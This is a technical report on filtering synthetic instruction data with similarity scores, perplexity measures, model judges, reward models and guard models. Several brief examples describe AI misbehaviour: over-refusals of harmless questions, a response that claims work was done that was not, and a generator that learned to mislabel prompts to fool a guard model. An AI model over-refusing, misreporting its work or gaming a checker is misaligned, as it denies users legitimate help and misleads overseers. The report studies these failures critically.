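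The right similarity threshold also depends on the task. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, used embeddings from the same family of models for two tasks. To merge labels such as "math calculation" and "mathematical calculation", they required a similarity above 0.91. To remove training instructions that resembled benchmark questions, they used a threshold of 0.45. The lower threshold removes more instructions, which makes sense there because a leaked benchmark question invalidates a test result, while losing a harmless instruction matters little.

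A developer also can't set a threshold on artificial errors and expect it to work on real ones. With Sinha's detector, where a higher score means a more suspicious answer, the threshold that caught 95% of false answers was 0.474 for swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval. This is because correct answers averaged 0.110 and swapped answers 0.493, far enough apart for a threshold between them, while on HaluEval correct answers averaged 0.302 and false ones 0.332.

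It is safer to set the threshold on a sample of the data the filter will process, using the filter's embedding model. Martynov and colleagues did this with expert instructions of each task type. For an on-topic test, a developer can score trusted instruction-answer pairs, shuffle the answers, score the new pairs and choose a threshold between the two sets of scores. If the two sets overlap heavily, the score is unsuitable for the task.

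### Perplexity and instruction-following difficulty

Likelihood filters use a language model's predictions instead of distances between texts. The basic measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. For a text x of N tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The same sum appears in the training objective for fine-tuning. Perplexity averages it over the tokens and reverses the logarithm. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The lowest value is 1, for a text the model predicts with certainty.

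Perplexity alone is a poor filter because it is high for both a random string of words and an original poem. In the experiment with 326,000 examples, Ivison and colleagues got an average score of 36.6 by choosing the examples with the highest perplexity and 41.3 by choosing those in the middle, compared with 47.5 by choosing at random.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) takes the question into account. It compares the perplexity of the answer A when the model has seen the question Q with its perplexity when the model has not:

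IFD = PPL(A|Q) / PPL(A)

If an answer has a perplexity of 12 on its own and 6 after the question, its IFD is 0.5, because the question made the answer much easier to predict. If the question instead raises the perplexity to 13, the IFD is 1.08. A question should not make its own answer harder to predict, so a value above 1 suggests that the question and answer don't match.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the measure as a ratio of average losses, which are the logarithms of these perplexities. The first example would then score log 6 / log 12 = 0.72. The two versions can rank examples differently, but both exceed 1 for the same examples. Li and colleagues discarded examples that scored above 1 and selected the highest-scoring of the rest, on the theory that a model learns most from instructions it cannot yet follow well.

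In early tests, a model trained on about 5% of the Alpaca data, chosen this way, did better than one trained on all of it. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 instructions. They preferred the 5% model's answers in 49 cases and the full-data model's in 26, and had no preference in 25. However, the 5% model scored 36.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the full-data model scored 41.7.

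An answer can score high because it is correct but unusual, or because it is wrong. If a question asks for a function that sorts a list, one answer might use a correct but uncommon algorithm and another might call a library function that does not exist. Both are hard for the model to predict even given the question, so both may score 0.9, while an ordinary correct answer may score 0.5. A filter that prefers high scores will then choose the invented function over the ordinary solution. The threshold at 1 does not help much, because a wrong answer on the right subject still shares enough vocabulary with the question that the question makes it easier to predict.

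The reverse error is also possible. If a model has learned a common misconception, an answer that repeats it will be unsurprising and an answer that corrects it may look difficult.

IFD has done less well in larger tests. In the experiment by Ivison and colleagues with 326,000 examples, it averaged 35.7, nearly 12 points below random choice. It beat random choice by 57.4 to 43.2 on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare chat responses, but scored 17.0 against 87.9 on SQuAD, which tests finding short answers in a passage. This may explain IFD's earlier success, since Li and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons of chat responses.

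### Predicting the question from the answer

Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, reverse the direction. They ask how much easier the question becomes to predict once a model has seen the answer. Their measure is called reverse mutual information (RMI):

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q|A)

To compute the second term, they give a model the answer, ask it for the most likely question, and read off the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the real question. The model does not write a question itself.

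Take a question with a perplexity of 20, such as a request for a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome. The perplexities below are invented, but they show how the score behaves:

| Answer | Perplexity of the question after the answer | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| Fits: code that compares the word with its reverse | 4 | log 20 − log 4 = 1.61 |
| Unrelated: a recipe for soup | 19 | log 20 − log 19 = 0.05 |
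| Echoes: repeats the request and adds little | 1.1 | log 20 − log 1.1 = 2.90 |

A low score is suspicious because a good answer normally contains clues to the question. In one example from the researchers' data, the question was "Hi!" and the answer began with the stray word "compensated", then offered help with Python. The pair's RMI was −0.13, meaning the answer made the question slightly harder to predict.

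A very high score is suspicious because the easiest way for an answer to make its question predictable is to repeat it. Another generated question asked how to "convert a gritty sulla matrix" into a "fairly crisp supra array". The terms are meaningless, but the answer repeated them, followed with generic code, and had an RMI of 3.37. A filter that kept the highest scores would have ranked this example near the top.

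The evidence that high scores indicate poor examples is weaker than the evidence that low scores do. Models trained on the quarter of the data with the lowest RMI did worse on both of the main coding tests than models trained on randomly chosen data. Models trained on the quarter with the highest RMI did slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other. Many good answers begin by restating the question, so the high-scoring examples probably include sound answers as well as empty ones.

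RMI scores are also comparable only between questions of similar perplexity. Since perplexity cannot fall below 1, RMI cannot exceed log PPL(Q). A simple question with a perplexity of 3 can reach at most log 3 = 1.10, even with a perfect answer, while the palindrome question reached 1.61 with an ordinary answer. A single ranking would therefore penalise simple questions. Lei and colleagues instead sort the examples into ten equal bins by PPL(Q) and rank RMI within each bin, from near 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

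The full method, QAQ, calculates these ranks with a strong model and a weak one, subtracts the weak model's rank from the strong model's, and keeps the quarter of examples with the largest difference. Both models should rank an echo high, because it is easy to recognise, and an unrelated answer low, so the difference is small in both cases. If only the strong model detects the connection between question and answer, the example is probably valid and models can still learn from it.

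The subtraction also discards some good data. An example that the strong model ranks at 0.95 and the weak model at 0.90 has a difference of only 0.05, whether it is an echo or a clear answer. An example with ranks of 0.4 and 0.1 scores higher, with a difference of 0.3, although neither rank indicates an especially informative answer.

### Results on code and mathematics

Lei and colleagues tested QAQ on about 310,000 synthetic coding examples. They used each method to select 25% of the data, trained the same 6.7-billion-parameter model on each selection, and measured the percentage of programming problems it solved on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks:

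| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 78.0 | 71.7 |
| QAQ | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| RMI rank between 50% and 75%, strong model only | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| RDS+ | 76.8 | 71.7 |
| Random choice | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Highest quarter by RMI | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Lowest quarter by RMI | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| IFD | 72.0 | 64.8 |

QAQ nearly matched the full dataset with a quarter of the examples and beat random selection on both tests. Its lead over RDS+ is much less certain. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 0.6-point difference is one problem. The researchers trained each model once and reported its best checkpoint, and a second run could easily put RDS+ ahead.

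The second model also added little to the scores. A filter that used only the strong model and kept a middle band of RMI did equally well on both tests. QAQ's advantage is that a developer does not have to choose the band by hand, and a suitable band may differ between datasets.

Disagreement between two models does seem to identify useful examples, but two further results cast doubt on the explanation about strong and weak models. When the researchers selected the examples that the weak model ranked higher than the strong one did, the score on HumanEval fell to 71.3, as the theory predicts, but the score on MBPP rose to 74.9, higher than with all the data. They also replaced the weak model with one that was better at coding than the "strong" model, and QAQ still scored 77.4 on HumanEval.

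Results on other data were mixed. On about 120,000 coding examples generated with the Magpie method, QAQ scored slightly lower than random selection on HumanEval (71.9 against 72.6) but higher on MBPP (68.3 against 63.8). QAQ did better on mathematics, where a model trained on the quarter it selected from 91,000 problems scored 91.6 on MATH-500, compared with 90.6 for a model trained on all of them and 87.8 for random selection.

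RMI is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the researchers simplified the request for the most likely question, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.88. When they computed PPL(Q) with no surrounding text, the correlation fell to 0.62. Questions are short, and without context the first few tokens are so hard to predict that they dominate the average. IFD changed much less in a similar test, with a correlation of 0.96, because answers are longer.

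All these tests have answers that a program can check, and none covers safety or open-ended advice, where RMI may work less well. "Sydney" probably makes a question about Australia's capital as easy to guess as "Canberra" does, so RMI, like embeddings, would fail to separate the wrong answer from the right one. A short refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits thousands of requests and reveals almost nothing about any of them, so its RMI should be close to zero. A filter that removes low scores could delete most of the short refusals in a dataset.

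## Scoring examples with a model judge

A model judge is a language model that scores examples against written criteria. It can draw on what it learned in training, so it may detect that "Sydney" is the wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital, an error that embeddings and likelihoods mostly miss. In comparisons with human labels, judges found most of the faulty examples but also discarded many sound ones. Adding a second judge may not help much, because both can accept the same errors.

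### Setting up a judge

A developer who wants to filter a dataset this way goes through five steps:

1. Write the criteria. Two people who apply them to the same example should usually reach the same verdict, so "makes no factual error" is a better criterion than "is high quality".
2. Choose the judge. It can be a large general model with a prompt, a small model trained for judging, or a reward model.
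3. Decide whether to ask for one overall score or a separate score for each criterion.
4. Set the threshold below which the filter discards an example.
5. Have people label a sample without seeing the scores, then count how many faulty examples the judge kept and how many sound ones it discarded.

Some model judges give almost every example a high score. In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) turned mathematical web pages into conversations for pre-training and tried scoring them with a language model. The model rated all of them highly, so they filtered with simple rules instead. Plotting the scores is enough to detect this failure, but when a judge does give low scores, checking that they go to the right examples requires human labels.

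### Filtering Alpaca with ChatGPT

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to filter the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset. They gave the model each instruction, input and response and asked it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored 4.5 or more.

They then trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model on the selected examples and compared them with the same models trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged the answers to 730 instructions from four test sets, and the models trained on the selected data won on all four. Three people also compared the larger models' answers to 160 of the instructions. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained on selected data in 63 cases and the one trained on all of Alpaca in 33, with 64 ties. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes on the selected data and 80 minutes on all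 of Alpaca.

Despite these gains, both models scored about two points lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, with the selected data than with all of it. The smaller model's score fell from 40.9 to 38.8. On three other benchmarks, both models improved by less than a point. The selected data still did better than a random selection of the same size on all four benchmarks and in GPT-4's comparisons.

ChatGPT scored the examples in half-point steps, which limited the choice of threshold. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples and 4.5 kept 9,229, so about 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, scored exactly 4. No threshold could separate the better of these from the worse. The model trained on the 39,000 examples did about as well as the one trained on the full dataset.

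A score below 4.5 is also weak evidence of a fault. Chen and colleagues applied the same threshold to GPT-4's responses to the Alpaca instructions and kept about a quarter of them. They kept a fifth of Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. GPT-4 is unlikely to have answered three quarters of the instructions inaccurately, so the filter probably kept the answers ChatGPT rated highest and discarded many correct ones.

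### One score or several

A single score does not show which criterion an example failed. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used a more detailed rubric to clean question-and-answer pairs about technical manuals, which they needed for testing models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct gave each pair points on four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (factual correctness) | 0 to 3 |
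| Relevance to the content | 0 to 2 |
| Clarity of language | 0 to 2 |
| Usefulness for training a model | 0 to 3 |

A model judge rated each instruction-answer pair out of 10, and only pairs rated 10 were kept. In one of the removed pairs, the instruction asked for the status, memory and CPU usage of a program, and the answer gave both memory and CPU as "Not specified".

When a judge adds up points, strengths on some criteria can make up for a serious fault on another. With a threshold of 8, a pair with 1 point for accuracy and full marks for everything else would pass. Requiring a perfect score prevents this, but it also discards pairs with any small deduction.

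The judge's prompt also left out the manual. With only the question and answer, the judge could recognise a vague question but had to assess accuracy from memory. When a teacher model generates pairs from documents, the developer can avoid this by including the source passage in the judge's prompt.

The order of the judge's output matters too, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation can influence a score only if it comes first. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the score on the first line and the explanation below it, whereas Bhushan and colleagues had their judge write a short explanation for each criterion before giving any points.

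Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, tested how best to combine several criteria. They had GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rank the sentences in 100 Wikipedia passages by criteria such as clarity, completeness and specificity. They then measured how close to the top it put the sentences that people had marked as evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One general question about quality | 0.352 |
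| One prompt per criterion, scores combined | 0.391 |
| All criteria in one prompt, ranks combined | 0.419 |
| One prompt per criterion, ranks combined | 0.463 |

Separate prompts worked best, but only when the researchers combined ranks instead of scores. A judge may give mostly 9s for clarity and mostly 5s for specificity, and ranks remove this difference in scale. With N criteria, the combined score of an item x is:

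s(x) = 1/rank₁(x) + 1/rank₂(x) + … + 1/rank_N(x)

This formula works for choosing the best of several candidates, but it does not guarantee that the winner is acceptable. With five criteria, an item that ranks first on two and fifth on three scores 1 + 1 + 3/5 = 2.6. An item that ranks second on all five scores only 2.5, even though it has no weak point.

Cho and Lee used five pass-or-fail checks for faults that should disqualify a question, such as giving away its own answer, and discarded any question that failed one. The checks were so strict that only 2,418 of 4,800 planned questions had a wording that passed all five, even though Cho and Lee generated ten wordings for each.

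### Small judges and reward models

Judging every example with a large model becomes expensive when there are hundreds of millions. Patel and colleagues, whose dataset has more than a billion pairs, used Flow Judge, a ready-made judge with 3.8 billion parameters. An answer scores 5 out of 5 only if it addresses the query without extra, vague or repetitive material. They report that the judge also removed badly filled templates and answers that the source document did not support.

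The scale runs from "irrelevant or off-topic" to a direct and concise answer, and truth is not a criterion at either end. The pipeline copies at least 80% of each answer from a web page, so a pair can score 5 even if the page is wrong.

A reward model needs no written rubric at all, because it learns from human preferences. Its usual training data consists of prompts x with two responses each, a preferred one y₁ and a rejected one y₂. Training adjusts the reward r to minimise:

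−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. The model learns to give y₁ a higher reward than y₂.

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, filtered instruction data with a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. For Alpaca, they kept examples that scored above 0. They give the scores of several examples, including these:

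| Instruction | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Define "economics" | A correct one-sentence definition | 6.44 |
| Assign a task to the design team | "The design team has been assigned the task…" | −0.006 |
| Compute 2³ + 3² | 11 | −3.09 |

In the second response, the model claims to have done work it has not done, as in the Alpaca response about the font size. The response's score missed the threshold by less than a hundredth of a point. The third response is wrong, as the correct answer is 17. Its low score does not prove that the reward model can do arithmetic, because the reward model may have learned only that people dislike bare numbers as answers.

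Du and colleagues also used the reward model to identify what a particular student model still needed to learn. They trained the student on a small, varied set of high-scoring examples, had it answer the other high-scoring instructions, and added some of those it answered badly to the training set. A model trained on 4,000 examples chosen this way did better than one trained on the whole pool of about 214,000. Because the method also selects for variety and for the student's weaknesses, this result does not show how much the initial quality filter contributed.

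### Answering the question again

A judge that reads a proposed answer may accept it because it is fluent. For questions with a single checkable answer, Yu and colleagues avoided this by not showing the model the answer. They call the method Answer-Consistency:

1. A model reasons step by step to write a new question together with its answer.
2. The same model sees only the question and answers it several times.
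3. The filter takes the most common of these answers and discards the example if it differs from the original one.

One study generated 5,000 examples and filtered them by comparing each question's original answer with new attempts at it, which left 2,926. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on all 5,000 averaged 53.0% on four mathematics and science tests, while one trained on the 2,926 averaged 57.2%. A simpler filter ignored the original answer and kept questions on which at least half of the new attempts agreed. It kept 4,034 examples, and a model trained on those averaged 55.1%.

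The method removes some correct examples. The model has an advantage when it writes a question and its solution together, so it may correctly answer a problem it cannot solve when it sees the question alone. A mismatch shows only that one of the two answers is wrong. Yu and colleagues accept this loss because they assume a rejected example is either mislabelled or too difficult.

Voting over several attempts corrects a model's occasional mistakes but reinforces its consistent ones. If a model makes 15 independent attempts at a question with two possible answers, and each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, because the question usually misleads the model, the majority is wrong about 95% of the time. If the model made the same mistake when it wrote the original answer, the example will probably pass.

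Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to compare responses against, so Yu and colleagues generated several responses to each instruction, had a reward model rate them, and used the lowest rating as the instruction's score. For example, an instruction whose responses get 9, 9, 2 and 8 scores 2. The idea is presumably that a clear instruction should lead to a good response every time, while an ambiguous or impossible one will sometimes lead to a bad one.

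The measured benefit was smaller than for mathematics. On two tests of chat responses, each scored by two judges, filtering raised the average from 53.9 to 54.7. Scores improved on AlpacaEval but fell slightly on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests. That may be because the lowest rating also applies to instructions that are clear but hard. When the researchers filtered instructions written by people, the average rose more, from 46.8 to 50.7.

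### How one threshold changes the mix of topics

If a judge tends to score some topics higher than others, a single threshold will remove more examples from the low-scoring topics even when those examples are just as good. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 cooking examples and 1,000 coding examples of equal quality, and the threshold keeps 600 of the cooking examples and 300 of the coding ones, coding falls from half of the dataset to a third.

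Reward models are especially prone to scoring different kinds of prompt on different scales, because their training formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Adding 2 to the reward of every response to a cooking question would leave the differences between those responses unchanged, so training does not directly penalise the shift. A reward of 3 may therefore mean something different for a recipe than for a program.

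Filtering by ChatGPT's scores also shifted the mix of examples. Chen and colleagues used keywords to find 718 coding examples in Alpaca, of which 85 (12%) passed the filter, compared with 18% of the whole dataset. The share of coding examples therefore fell by a third, from 1.4% to 0.9%. The smaller model trained on the selected data matched or beat the one trained on all of Alpaca in 22 of 29 skills, but it had no advantage in coding. More of the coding answers may have been inaccurate, as ChatGPT's scores implied, but removing them still left the model with fewer coding examples to learn from.

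One solution is to compare examples only with others on the same topic, as Yu and colleagues did when they kept the best of 32 instructions from each prompt. This preserved the mix of topics, but it kept one instruction per prompt even if all 32 were poor. A developer could remove broken examples with a low threshold for the whole dataset and rank the rest within each topic.

A single helpfulness threshold could remove nearly all refusals, so a developer can score them separately against a safety rubric.

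### How well judges match people

Cho and Lee report enough detail to count both kinds of error. They were building benchmark questions from financial, legal and patent documents. Their first filter used GPT-5 Nano to check individual facts from the documents and discard any that were incomplete, trivial or merely about the document's structure. People then labelled 240 of these facts using the same rubric:

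| Human label | Discarded by the judge | Kept by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 69 | 8 |
| Sound | 51 | 112 |

Filtering reduced the share of faulty facts from 32% (77 of 240) to 6.7% (8 of 120). The judge removed 90% of the faulty facts, but also 31% of the sound ones (51 of 163).

These figures need a small correction because Cho and Lee sampled equal numbers of discarded and kept facts, whereas the judge kept about 57% of the full collection. Weighting the counts to match suggests that about 29% of all the facts were faulty and that the judge discarded about 26% of the sound ones. The 6.7% figure does not change, because it depends only on the facts the judge kept.

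The second filter checked the finished questions and was less accurate. It caught 61 faulty questions and missed 12, but it also discarded 59 sound ones (35%) and kept 108. In this sample, it reduced the share of faulty questions from 30% to 10%.

Cho and Lee accept these losses because a faulty benchmark question distorts every later test. In training data, by contrast, a few bad examples do little harm to a student model, and a developer can cheaply replace most of the good examples lost, though not always the rare kinds.

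Bhushan and colleagues checked their judge on 100 pairs, 24 of which people had labelled as ill-formed. Pairs needed a perfect score to pass, but the judge still gave full marks to seven of the ill-formed pairs and removed the other 17 (about 71%).

They do not report how many sound pairs the judge removed, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The judge removed 827 of the 2,694 pairs in the two full test sets. If the rates in the labelled samples held throughout, about 540 of those were ill-formed and the other 290 were sound, or about 15% of all the sound pairs. The labelled samples had only 50 pairs from each set, so the true figure could be quite different.

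In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used model judges to check labels instead of answers. They generated pairs of customer-service conversations and instructed the AI agent to perform better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier. The instructions determined the label, but the agent did not always follow them well enough for people to see the difference. In a sample of 150 pairs, the majority of three people agreed with 73.3% of the labels. Two judges then discarded any pair in which they preferred the conversation labelled as worse, and the majority agreed with 84.6% of the labels on the remaining 104 pairs.

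### Lenient judges and tied scores

Chang and colleagues also tested 25 language models as judges. Each model scored 2,000 conversations one at a time, from 0 to 1. A model was correct about a pair of conversations if it scored the better one higher, and a tie counted as an error. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to 85.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Qwen3-4B's main weakness as a judge was that it failed to distinguish between examples, and most of its errors were ties. It gave an average score of 0.80 and rated both conversations equally in 57% of pairs. When its scores differed, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. The pairs without ties were probably easier, so the real gap between the two models is likely larger.

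More lenient judges were generally less accurate. A finer scale may not be enough to fix this, because the models could already choose any number between 0 and 1, but Qwen3-4B used only 17 different values. A developer can instead ask the judge to compare two examples directly, or average several scores for each example.

Accuracy also depended on the task. Averaged over all 25 models, it was 80% for friendliness but only 62% for clarity. Judges distinguished bad conversations from acceptable ones in 73% of pairs, but distinguished acceptable from good ones in only 63%. This suggests that a judge will be more reliable at removing the worst examples than at picking out the best, which is what *AlpaGasus* tried to do.

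### Length, position and a preference for related models

Judges often prefer longer answers. If developers train a model on those preferences, its answers can become longer and longer. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by combining reward with response length, so that the shorter of two responses won when their scores were similar.

Long answers may also be harder to judge correctly. Bhushan and colleagues used a second judge to compare models' answers with reference answers. When the models had relevant passages to work from, their answers averaged 135 words, and the judge agreed with people 97% of the time. Without the passages, the answers averaged 196 words, and it agreed 84% of the time. Length may not be the only cause, because the answers without passages also contained more invented details. A more direct test is to add a sentence of padding to some answers and see whether their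 scores rise.

Some model judges favour one of two responses because it comes first or second. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders. They counted a model as the winner if it won both times, or won once and tied once. If GPT-4 had always chosen the first response, each model would have won once, and the result would have been a tie. The share of verdicts that change with the order is a simple measure of this bias.

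Chang and colleagues used less compute by showing each pair to the judge only once, in random order. This stops position bias from consistently favouring one side, but the bias can still make individual verdicts wrong.

Judges can favour their own output or that of related models. Researchers call it "preference leakage" when a link between the generator and the judge inflates the scores. For example, the two may belong to the same model family, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

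*AlpaGasus* was open to this problem at every stage, because one OpenAI model wrote the responses, another selected them and a third compared the trained models. Two results suggest that family preference does not fully explain the paper's findings. People also preferred the model trained on the selected data, and when Anthropic's Claude 2 did the filtering instead, the resulting model still beat the full-data version on three of the four test sets.

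Cho and Lee also used related models, GPT-5 to write the questions and GPT-5 Nano to check them. Measured against human labels, GPT-5 Nano showed no sign of general leniency, rejecting many more sound questions than it accepted faulty ones. But without an unrelated judge for comparison, the labels do not show whether GPT-5 Nano overlooked particular faults that the two models share.

The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the teacher. If several teachers wrote the data, a developer can also compare the judge's scores with human ratings to check whether the judge overrates one teacher's examples more than the others'. The choice of judge also matters because its selections can pass some of its traits on to the student.

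### When two judges agree

Two judges can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. Suppose each accepts 20% of faulty examples. If their errors are independent, only 4% of faulty examples get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, 20% do, and the second judge adds nothing. The judges agree more often in the second case, so high agreement can be a sign that their errors overlap.

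The sample of 150 pairs from Chang and colleagues shows how little a second judge can add. People disagreed with 40 of the original labels. The first judge, an NVIDIA model, removed 22 of those pairs along with 14 correctly labelled ones. The second, an OpenAI model, saw the 114 pairs that remained:

| Label, according to people | Pairs the second judge saw | Pairs it approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 88 (92%) |
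| Wrong | 18 | 16 (89%) |

The second judge approved wrong labels almost as often as correct ones, so its approval was very little evidence that a label was correct. The two judges came from different companies, but together they accepted 16 of the 40 wrong labels.

The second judge may have been lenient in general, or it may have shared the first judge's errors. The data can't separate these explanations because the second judge saw only pairs that the first had approved. The same OpenAI model had also written the instructions that told the agent how to behave, which may have made it more likely to accept the labels. People can disagree about which of two conversations is clearer, so some of the 16 labels may be debatable.

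When several judges miss the same factual error, the most likely cause is that they all lack the relevant knowledge. Any judge without knowledge of how Bitcoin signatures work could approve GPT-3's unworkable payment scheme from *Self-Instruct*, and using three such judges would not help.

Adding a check that works differently is more useful than adding another similar judge. A program can run generated code or redo a calculation, and a judge with the source document can look for claims that the document does not support. Human reviewers should also label some of the examples that every judge approved, because auditing only the disagreements would miss errors the judges share.

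## Checking examples and whole datasets against a safety standard

A judge that scores general quality may rate a harmful answer highly because the answer can be accurate, clear and complete, so developers check safety separately. Guard models and judges with a written policy check one example at a time, which works when the harm is visible in the text. Some flaws cause harm only when they recur across a dataset, and developers have to check many examples together to find them.

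### Why a quality score is not a safety score

Suppose a teacher model generates the request "How can I get into my neighbour's flat while he is away?" and an answer explaining how to open the lock. The ten-point rubric that Bhushan and colleagues used for technical manuals could give this pair full marks if the answer is accurate, relevant, clear and useful. The response "I can't help with that" might earn three points for accuracy and two for clarity, but little for relevance or usefulness. A threshold of 8 would then keep the instructions for opening the lock and discard the refusal.

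No other threshold fixes this, because the refusal ranks below the harmful answer. The standard has to depend on the request. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, write it as two conditions on a model's response y to a request x:

Pr[y ∈ S(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, if x is harmful

Pr[y ∈ H(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, if x is harmless

S(x) is the set of responses that the safety policy allows, and H(x) contains only those that are also helpful. For a harmful request, S(x) typically includes refusals and safe alternatives. Refusing a harmless request breaks no safety rule but isn't helpful, so that refusal is in S(x) but not in H(x). The constants ε and δ are the small error rates that the developer tolerates.

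### Four kinds of example

A developer can use the same two conditions to decide which training pairs to keep. In the table, the keyword filter discards any pair that contains "kill", "poison", "bomb" or "weapon".

| Request | Response | Right decision | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: "How can I get into my neighbour's flat while he is away?" | Complies: explains how to open the lock | Discard | Keeps it |
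| Harmful: "How do I get rid of next door's dog for good?" | Refuses: "I won't help you poison or hurt a dog. If the barking is the problem, you could…" | Keep | Discards it |
| Harmless: "How do I kill a frozen program on Linux?" | Complies: gives the command | Keep | Discards it |
| Harmless: "What tactics did the rebels use in the Cuban Revolution?" | Refuses: "This topic is too sensitive for me to discuss" | Discard | Keeps it |

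These examples show each possible error. A keyword filter would classify many other pairs correctly, such as those with instructions for building a bomb, but it makes systematic errors on refusals. A good refusal often names the harm and explains the objection, so the filter removes the most informative refusals and leaves the vague ones. Searching for phrases like "I can't help" doesn't solve the problem, because it finds justified refusals along with over-refusals.

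Over-refusals like the one in the table can look reasonable. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a whole dataset of them, in which it declined ordinary history questions by saying the topic was sensitive or controversial.

A developer can keep a request and replace only its bad response. The lock question can stay if a refusal replaces the explanation, and the question about Cuba can stay if a model answers it.

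Some pairs are hard to place in the table. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the instructions counts as compliance. A harmless request can also get an unsafe answer, like the advice about sleeping pills and wine, so a filter has to check both the request and the response.

### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, often with a category such as self-harm or fraud. When used to filter training pairs, it should classify the request and response together, because whether a response is safe can depend on the request. For example, "Yes, a small glass is fine" is a safe answer to a question about drinking orange juice but a dangerous answer to one about giving a baby whisky.

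A filter that uses a guard model with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" will keep every over-refusal (a refusal of a harmless request), since a refusal contains nothing unsafe. Some guard models, such as WildGuard, also label refusals. With separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, a program can discard unsafe responses and over-refusals and keep the rest.

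Guard models can be small. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained one with 300 million parameters at Apple, and in an early comparison it did slightly better than a model with 7 billion. They measured accuracy mainly with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter with 90% recall and 31% precision, for example, has an F1 of 0.46. After further training on generated examples, the small model's F1 varied widely between test sets:

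| Test set | F1 |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.87 |
| WildGuard | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.62 |
| ToxicChat | 0.57 |

The model's F1 of 0.87 on HarmBench is less impressive than it looks because the set contains only unsafe prompts, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 1. The score means that the model caught about 78% of the unsafe prompts, and a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 1.

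Ilin and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI set includes kinds of harm missing from their training data. That doesn't explain the ToxicChat result, because the training data included ToxicChat examples. A guard model, like a model judge, therefore needs testing on a labelled sample of the data it will filter. The sample needs to include responses as well as prompts, since these tests used only prompts.

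### Voting by several models

A developer can also have several general language models vote. Ilin and colleagues used a vote to clean the synthetic prompts for their guard model. A language model had written each prompt to be either safe or unsafe, but the result did not always match the intended label. The filter works as follows:

1. Several models read the prompt along with a list of harm categories. Each labels it safe or unsafe, names any category that applies and gives a confidence level.
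2. The majority label becomes the verdict.
3. If the verdict contradicts the intended label and the confidence is above a threshold, the filter discards the prompt.
4. If the intended label is an unsafe category and the models do not identify the prompt as unsafe, the filter discards it whatever the confidence.
5. It keeps all other prompts.

Under these rules, the filter removes a prompt meant to be unsafe if the models label it harmless with low confidence, but it keeps a prompt meant to be safe, as a safe example, even if they label it harmful with low confidence. Wrongly keeping a harmful prompt as safe is the more dangerous error in instruction data, so a developer could send prompts kept this way to human reviewers. The models would also have to vote on the responses, which Ilin and colleagues did not need because their guard model takes only prompts as input.

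The paper gives no separate result for the vote, so it is unclear how much the vote helped. One experiment does show why intended labels need checking. The researchers rewarded the generator for prompts that were hard for the guard model to classify, and it learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. After two rounds, the guard model's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen from 0.57 to 0.47.

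Ilin and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping only synthetic prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with those of real prompts. This raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. The gain may be smaller elsewhere because the real prompts came from the same collection as the test data.

### Giving a judge the written policy

A guard model learns its standard from labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires more training, whereas a general model can apply a new rule as soon as it is added to the prompt. If a bank forbids its assistant to recommend individual shares, a general model given that rule can flag "Buy Nestlé", which a guard model trained on crime and self-harm would probably label safe.

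The judge should report refusals separately instead of giving them a low score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, do this in a benchmark for trained models, and a filter could use the same method. Their judges give a response a number from 0 (the worst behaviour) to 100, or else a special refusal mark. The program reads the probability of every possible answer, not only the one the judge would choose:

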